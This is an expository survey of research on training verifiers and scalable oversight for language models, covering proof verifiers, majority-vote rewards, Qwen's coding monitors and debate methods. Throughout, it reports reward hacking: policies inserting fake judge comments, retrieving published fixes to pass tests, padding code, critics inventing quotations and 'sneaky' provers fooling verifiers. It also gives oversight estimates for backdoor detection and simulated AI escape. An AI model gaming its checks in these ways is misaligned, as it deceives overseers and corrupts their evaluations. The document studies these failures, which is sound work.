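Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs from three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, plus part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

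These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, which makes more than 4,000 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Every problem that the experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. This is encouraging, but the three competitions have only 24 problems in total.

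DeepSeek's experts also graded its model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

The model's own verifier graded the remaining tests. It scored the generator above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition, and it scored the generator's proofs of 31 olympiad shortlist problems higher after repeated revision. These results are weaker evidence because the generator had been trained to satisfy this kind of verifier and the other models had not.

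The expert grades show that a verifier can go through two rounds without new human labels and still guide a generator to correct proofs. But experts had scored proofs of contest problems before the first round and could still score such proofs after the last, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method would keep a verifier accurate on proofs that no expert could check.

### Later verifiers and research mathematics

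In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds a flaw. Suppose each of eight independent checks has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. A majority of them will almost never find it, but at least one will 83% of the time. If each check also has a 2% chance of a false alarm on a correct proof, the rule will wrongly reject that proof 15% of the time.

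The most efficient version checks the whole proof first and then examines smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, it raised the share of faulty proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Some of those lost "correct" proofs were wrong. The researchers examined 20 proofs that human graders had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, and its objection was nonsense in only two. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Human labels can therefore be a source of mistakes when the verifier is strong.

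*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also follows DeepSeek's approach. It trains a verifier with rewards from a meta-verifier that compares its analyses with experts' judgments, and accepts a proof only if all eight checks pass. The verifier scored 82.1 on a measure the paper calls Rough F1, well ahead of GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. Its reward still depends on expert judgments, while the reward in DeepSeek's last two rounds did not.

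Researchers also use separate generators and verifiers on open problems. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a Gemini-based agent called Aletheia (unrelated to the verifier test of that name) has applied a loop of generating, verifying and revising to research mathematics as well as olympiad problems. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps its prover and verifier separate because sharing context had led to circular reasoning. The system produced original, complete proofs for five of 18 research projects proposed by experts, in fields including algebraic geometry and probability. QED shows that language-model verifiers can help produce new mathematics, but it uses its verifier to direct a search and doesn't retrain it on the results.

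Formal proof could provide trustworthy labels for such retraining. *Turing Agent* (2026) reports a DeepSeek-based system that completed formal verification for three previously unresolved problems in theoretical computer science, from a collection OpenAI released in October 2026. Proofs that pass formal verification, and attempts found to contain errors, could be used to identify and correct wrong judgments by a verifier of ordinary-language proofs.

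### Rewards from the policy's own votes

A simpler way to update the reward is to take a majority vote over the policy's own answers. The policy answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The standard of correctness then changes with the policy at every step, and nothing outside the policy corrects it.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what this does in a simple case. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and the most common answer has probability $p$. The best policy under this objective gives it the probability

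$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 418 in 40% of attempts and with the correct 408 in 35%. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds of training to this optimum raise the share of 418 to 93% and reduce the share of 408 to about 4%. If 408 had initially been slightly more common than 418, the same training would have made the model almost always right.

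Voting can work at first even when the winning answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If a model gives eight wrong answers to a question and only two of them match, those two win the vote and wrongly earn rewards, but the other six correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right. Once all eight answers are the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

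He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems. Rewards based on voting initially worked as well as rewards based on known answers, or better, but accuracy later fell while the voting reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He and colleagues tried changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers, but even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

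Other rewards based on the model's confidence failed differently. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short answers, so the model's answers became too short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model lowered the average by repeating itself.

In a voting run with a similar model in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), nearly every answer became "1". The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on AIME 2025 problems ended up giving almost always the same answer to each problem across samples, and it got every problem wrong.

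The method is safer on small sets of problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. One model even improved on other competition problems after training on 32 for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that it memorised those answers without changing its general way of reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests another way to look at such results, by checking whether the errors across a batch of questions push the model in the same direction. If they don't, they may largely cancel out when training combines them.

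Average accuracy can hide the damage done by training on votes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained this way lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although their accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. The models had become more consistent on problems they already tended to solve.

### A small amount of outside checking

A proof checker can stop the policy from being rewarded for its own popular mistakes. In one study described by Gupta and Joshi, a majority vote still chose the policy's answer, but that answer also had to pass a Lean proof check. This did about as well as training on known answers. For one of three models, the two averages across nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. Translating answers into Lean can introduce errors, and the system's precision was 84.5%.

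Even a poor verifier can help if developers use it cautiously. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra votes to answers that a tool-based verifier supports. Suppose five of eight attempts at a problem give 418 and three give 408. If each supported answer counts as three votes, and the verifier supports two of the 408s and none of the 418s, 408 wins by seven votes to five.

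According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers this verifier supported were correct, yet the weighted votes beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. One plausible reason is that the verifier's mistakes were spread over many different wrong answers, while its correct verdicts supported the same right one. Discarding every unsupported answer, however, made results worse.

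Known answers for a fifth of the problems can also prevent collapse, as mentioned earlier, but only if researchers choose the problems well. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) measures how much harm each voted label does. Correcting the most harmful labels greatly reduced collapse. However, the measure is defined as zero when the vote is right, so calculating it exactly requires knowing the answers. On unsolved problems, a developer would have to estimate where the votes are most misleading and then obtain trustworthy answers to those problems, which may be the hardest ones.

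A model can sometimes usefully check its own work. In an experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen models judged their own solutions while training on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Reward accuracy dipped after about 200 steps, apparently because the policy was exploiting its own judgments, and then recovered while the true reward kept rising. A Countdown solution is easy to check by doing the arithmetic, so the model could use a skill it already had. Even so, one base model learned with only one of two versions of the checking instructions.

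He et al. argue that rewards from outside the model stay reliable as the policy improves, and they list DeepSeekMath-V2 among the methods that use such rewards, alongside compilers and proof checkers. The argument holds for proof checkers, but DeepSeek's verifier is a language model, and in its last two rounds it learned from labels it had helped to produce. Its main advantage over voting is that a few confirmed flaws can outweigh dozens of approvals, so a mistake isn't marked correct just because it is common.

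### Qwen's verifiers for programming

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team argued in *The Verification Horizon* that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as a policy grows more capable, so the verifier has to develop along with it. The team wants a verifier to be cheap enough to use at scale, to reflect what the user really wants (*faithfulness*), and to stay accurate as the policy optimises against it (*robustness*). Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only part of what users want. Language-model judges are also cheap, and more faithful than tests, but they are easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

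The Qwen team trained a model to fix real software problems, using tests as the reward. Some attempts passed by finding the published fix. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The team added a monitor that checked the model's commands, web visits and edits for such shortcuts and penalised them. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts and added any new kind of shortcut to the monitor's list.

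Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved with a detected shortcut averaged 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. Clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total share of tasks that passed the tests fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer looking only at test results would have preferred the model that used more shortcuts. But the same monitor was also used to classify solutions as clean, so any shortcut it missed would be counted as a clean solution.

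For website generation, the team compared static judges, which looked at code or screenshots, with an interactive judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a real browser. Policies learned to get higher scores from the static judges by writing longer and longer code. Policies trained with the interactive judge scored higher on tests, and their code length stayed stable.

The team also collected 125,528 work sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant, and used a language model to label the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% positive, since satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing. Training directly on this feedback raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The team chose not to fit a reward model to the feedback because a policy could learn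 to exploit it. Users can still approve code with a fault they haven't noticed.

An AI agent evaluated whole software projects, written from scratch, by running its own tests. Early versions sometimes repaired the code before scoring it or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the agent chose the best of up to four projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. Adding more detailed rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

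### Whether every fixed reward fails

Taken literally, the Qwen team's claim is false. The rules of Go and a correct proof kernel don't become less accurate as players or provers improve. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. But, as with the halting problem, a fixed verifier can avoid this difficulty by accepting only programs that come with a proof.

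The claim is much more plausible for verifiers that approximate what people want. In the experiments described earlier, policies often exploited fixed judges, though some runs ended before any exploit appeared. It is reasonable to expect a fixed learned verifier to fail eventually, though not necessarily in every run.

The Qwen team's results don't show that updating was necessary, because the main experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. A fairer test of the claim would also include a monitor left unchanged after the first interval. The interactive web judge improved results through a better design, and the evaluator for whole projects doesn't yet change with the policy.

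*Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested this more directly and found that refitting a reward model to the results of running code preserved far more of the real reward than keeping the model fixed. Gupta and Joshi compare two rewards based on the model's own confidence, one frozen and one that changed with the policy. The policy exploited the frozen reward after about 100 steps, while the changing one kept working for the 150 steps tested. In longer runs by other researchers, however, rewards of this kind collapsed even though they kept changing.

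Updating the verifier seems to help most when it adds information that the policy's mistakes haven't already affected. The Qwen team's AI reviewer could provide such information because a policy that downloads a published fix leaves a record in its list of commands. A subtle false assumption in a research plan leaves no such record, and a reviewer that shares the assumption will add nothing new to the verifier.

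## Making hard outputs checkable through critique and debate

Developers can make outputs easier to judge instead of training a verifier to judge harder ones. A person or a weak model that can't assess a long proof may still be able to assess one line of it. If another model, which may be as capable as the policy, does the harder job of finding the line that matters, the judge only has to answer the kind of question it already answers well.

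### Pointing out flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of this help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to write critiques that each named a specific flaw in a summary. For example, one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

People who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people who saw critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also generally better at criticising their own summaries.

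However, Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could detect flaws they didn't describe, and found no clear trend of the gap between detection and description closing as models grew.

A critique can show that an output is faulty but not that it is correct, so how strongly passing suggests that an output is correct depends on how reliably the critic finds faults. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are faulty and the judge never accepts a mistaken criticism. If the critic exposes 90% of the faulty outputs, about 91% of the outputs that pass are correct. If it exposes only half of them, about 67% are.

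Critics also report flaws that don't exist. DeepSeek dealt with this by training a meta-verifier to check the criticisms. Another option is to let the generator rebut them.

### A debate about prime numbers

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models take turns making short statements and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

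A judge can settle a long claim by checking one step. Suppose a proposer claims that there are 19 prime numbers below 64, when there are 18. The judge doesn't want to test every number, so the proposer has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The critic says which count is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left for the judge to check.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | Half the critic disputes |
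|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 in 48–55, 2 in 56–63 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 in 48–51, 1 in 52–55 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 in 48–49, 1 in 50–51 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 for 50, 1 for 51 | 51 |

The judge checks six additions and one number. The proposer loses because 51 is 3 × 17, so it is not prime. Two correct counts can't add up to a false total, so at every split the proposer has to give a false count for at least one half. A proposer who had said 18 could have given correct counts throughout and won. For a range of a trillion numbers, the debate would need about 40 splits.

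Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how far this could go. Let $H$ be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model supplies an answer for it to check, it can handle NP. With one objection from a critic, a claim about question $q$ succeeds if

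$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, some argument $x$ convinces the judge whatever objection $y$ the critic raises. Each further turn adds another "some" or "whatever". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

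In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater each chose three of the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, which made lying harder than it would be in most arguments.

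### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, the critic knew which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) shows how a dishonest proposer can exploit a critic who doesn't know where the error is. Its simplest example is the challenge number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest proposer can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and say that none contains a factor. The critic knows the argument is wrong somewhere but can't say where. If the critic picks a range at random, the check will probably miss the error.

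They call this an *obfuscated argument*. Barnes and Christiano were running debates between people about physics, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The problem therefore extends beyond this example, which a judge might learn to distrust because factoring is known to be hard. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. They only need to keep choosing plausible subclaims that would each have about an even chance of being true if the main answer were false. After several rounds, some of these subclaims will probably be false, and the debater can build on those.

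The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater says every step is sound, the other says there must be an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines is correct.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

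### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. A *prover* defends an answer, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each claim is. In outline, a round works like this:

1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
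2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover wins or loses the difference.
5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and that verdict settles the final bet.

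Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true and gives a 0% chance that all four are true. The prover picks one at random and bets that 75% is too low. When that subclaim is checked directly, the prover gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. An honest prover that can recognise all four as true would gain 0.25 every time. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the dishonest prover, even though nobody finds the flaw.

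The guarantee holds only if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly, so a hunch that the main claim is true isn't enough. It also requires *stability*. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a modest number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 10, because a 1% risk of error in each step can add up to a 10% risk for the conclusion. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 when $\rho$ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

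The number of subclaims must also stay small. Going from four to ten per round multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about 650,000. And training has to reach an equilibrium in which the estimator responds nearly as well as possible to the prover's strategy, and the prover does as well as it can given that response. If all this holds, the prover ends up answering almost all questions correctly. (The original version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which a revision of July 2026 corrects.)

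When no stable argument exists, even a prover with a correct argument can lose. This is the safer error, but it means that a policy in training gets no reward for some true claims. Mathematical proofs are an obvious case, since one bad step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such claims to a proof checker like Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

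### Solutions a weaker model can follow

Developers can also train the generator to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. They therefore trained a generator and a smaller verifier in alternating rounds:

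1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. The generator learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones.

The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people who had limited time and had played no part in the training judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. What made a solution easy for a small model to check apparently made it easier for people too.

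The helpful generator solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this drop in performance a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solutions became easier to follow without becoming less accurate, though the paper leaves a proper test with human readers to future work.

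Kirchner's method used known answers to reward both roles and to train the verifier. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a similar limit. It trains a strong model on a weaker model's critiques, but keeps only those that lead to a correct revised answer. Developers would have to train on solved problems and hope that the clarity carries over to unsolved ones.

### When the judge falls further behind

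Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one as the gap in their abilities grows. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbots answered better. As in chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They had models of different strengths play against each other in four games and fitted lines to the results.

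"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when a model is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a simulated AI escape. These figures allow for oversight in several stages, with each overseen model helping to oversee a stronger one. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows. A debate judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so even the 51.7% for debate is close to having no oversight.

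The trends within debate were more encouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. But in the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did. Engels and colleagues only prompted models to deceive, so a model trained to win debates might be harder to judge. Their estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue.

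### Debate without training

One use of debate is to help a judge label answers more accurately. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They compared debate with a one-sided version in which a model defended its own answer unopposed.

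Debate improved the judge's labels in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In those pairs, the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before.

Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing in any of the five pairs, so almost all of the benefit came from one good critique.

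### Debate as a training reward

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debaters trained against themselves. But a developer who uses debate as a reward mainly wants the policy's own answers to improve.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both generator and critic, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, whose known answers the researchers used only to measure the results. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remainder, so six favourable votes gave the generator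 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The two-point improvement closes about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. The third column matters more, because a developer without known answers wouldn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, the policy learned to insert comments made to look like they came from the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its responses before training was a third complete. When training included a critic, the policy didn't develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps.

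The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They expect this kind of exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because only attacks earned a reward.

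When the judge was weakened by a ban on reasoning and a 50-word limit, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

It isn't clear whether the critic has to be trained along with the generator. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics gave no benefit, and concluded that joint training was essential. The research group Arcadia Alignment found the opposite in 2026. Instead of training, it sampled many solutions and critiques and favoured those that scored best, which takes less compute. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques gave no measurable further gain. The experiment used 28 questions and much weaker optimisation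 than a training run, so the generator may never have been optimised enough for a fixed critic to fail.

A better critic may not help if the judge doesn't believe it. In another experiment, Kenton's team used known answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. This may be partly because the judge had to rule on the final answer. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Debate is supposed to avoid this by giving the judge a single step to check.

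### Knowledge that can't be argued step by step

Debate suits some judgments that look like pure intuition. The commentators who doubted AlphaGo's move 37, for example, could have had two copies of the program play on from that position. Even a novice can count the score at the end, as Irving and colleagues point out, but the result of one game is only weak evidence about one move.

Debate can settle a claim about data in the same way if the judge can inspect the records. A critic who disputes the average of a million measurements can dispute the average of one half, then of a quarter, and so on until the judge only has to look up a single measurement. The judge can't look it up if the measurements exist only in a company's private files or in what the model learned during training.

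Much expert knowledge is of this second kind. An experienced chemist may be right to feel 90% confident that a reaction will fail, because hundreds of similar ones did, but be unable to give a layperson an argument that justifies 90%. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions rest on knowledge like this, and that using it would require trusting what a model has learned from data. That brings back the problem of generalisation that debate was meant to avoid. The chemist's track record could help, but somebody has to collect it, and it is weaker evidence about reactions unlike the earlier ones.

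Debate also depends on the judge being right about the claim on which the argument ends. If people share a false belief about chemistry, a debater can win by resting its argument on that belief, and training will then reward answers that people approve of instead of true ones. An honest opponent can try to refute the belief, but that may require an experiment that neither model can run during the debate.
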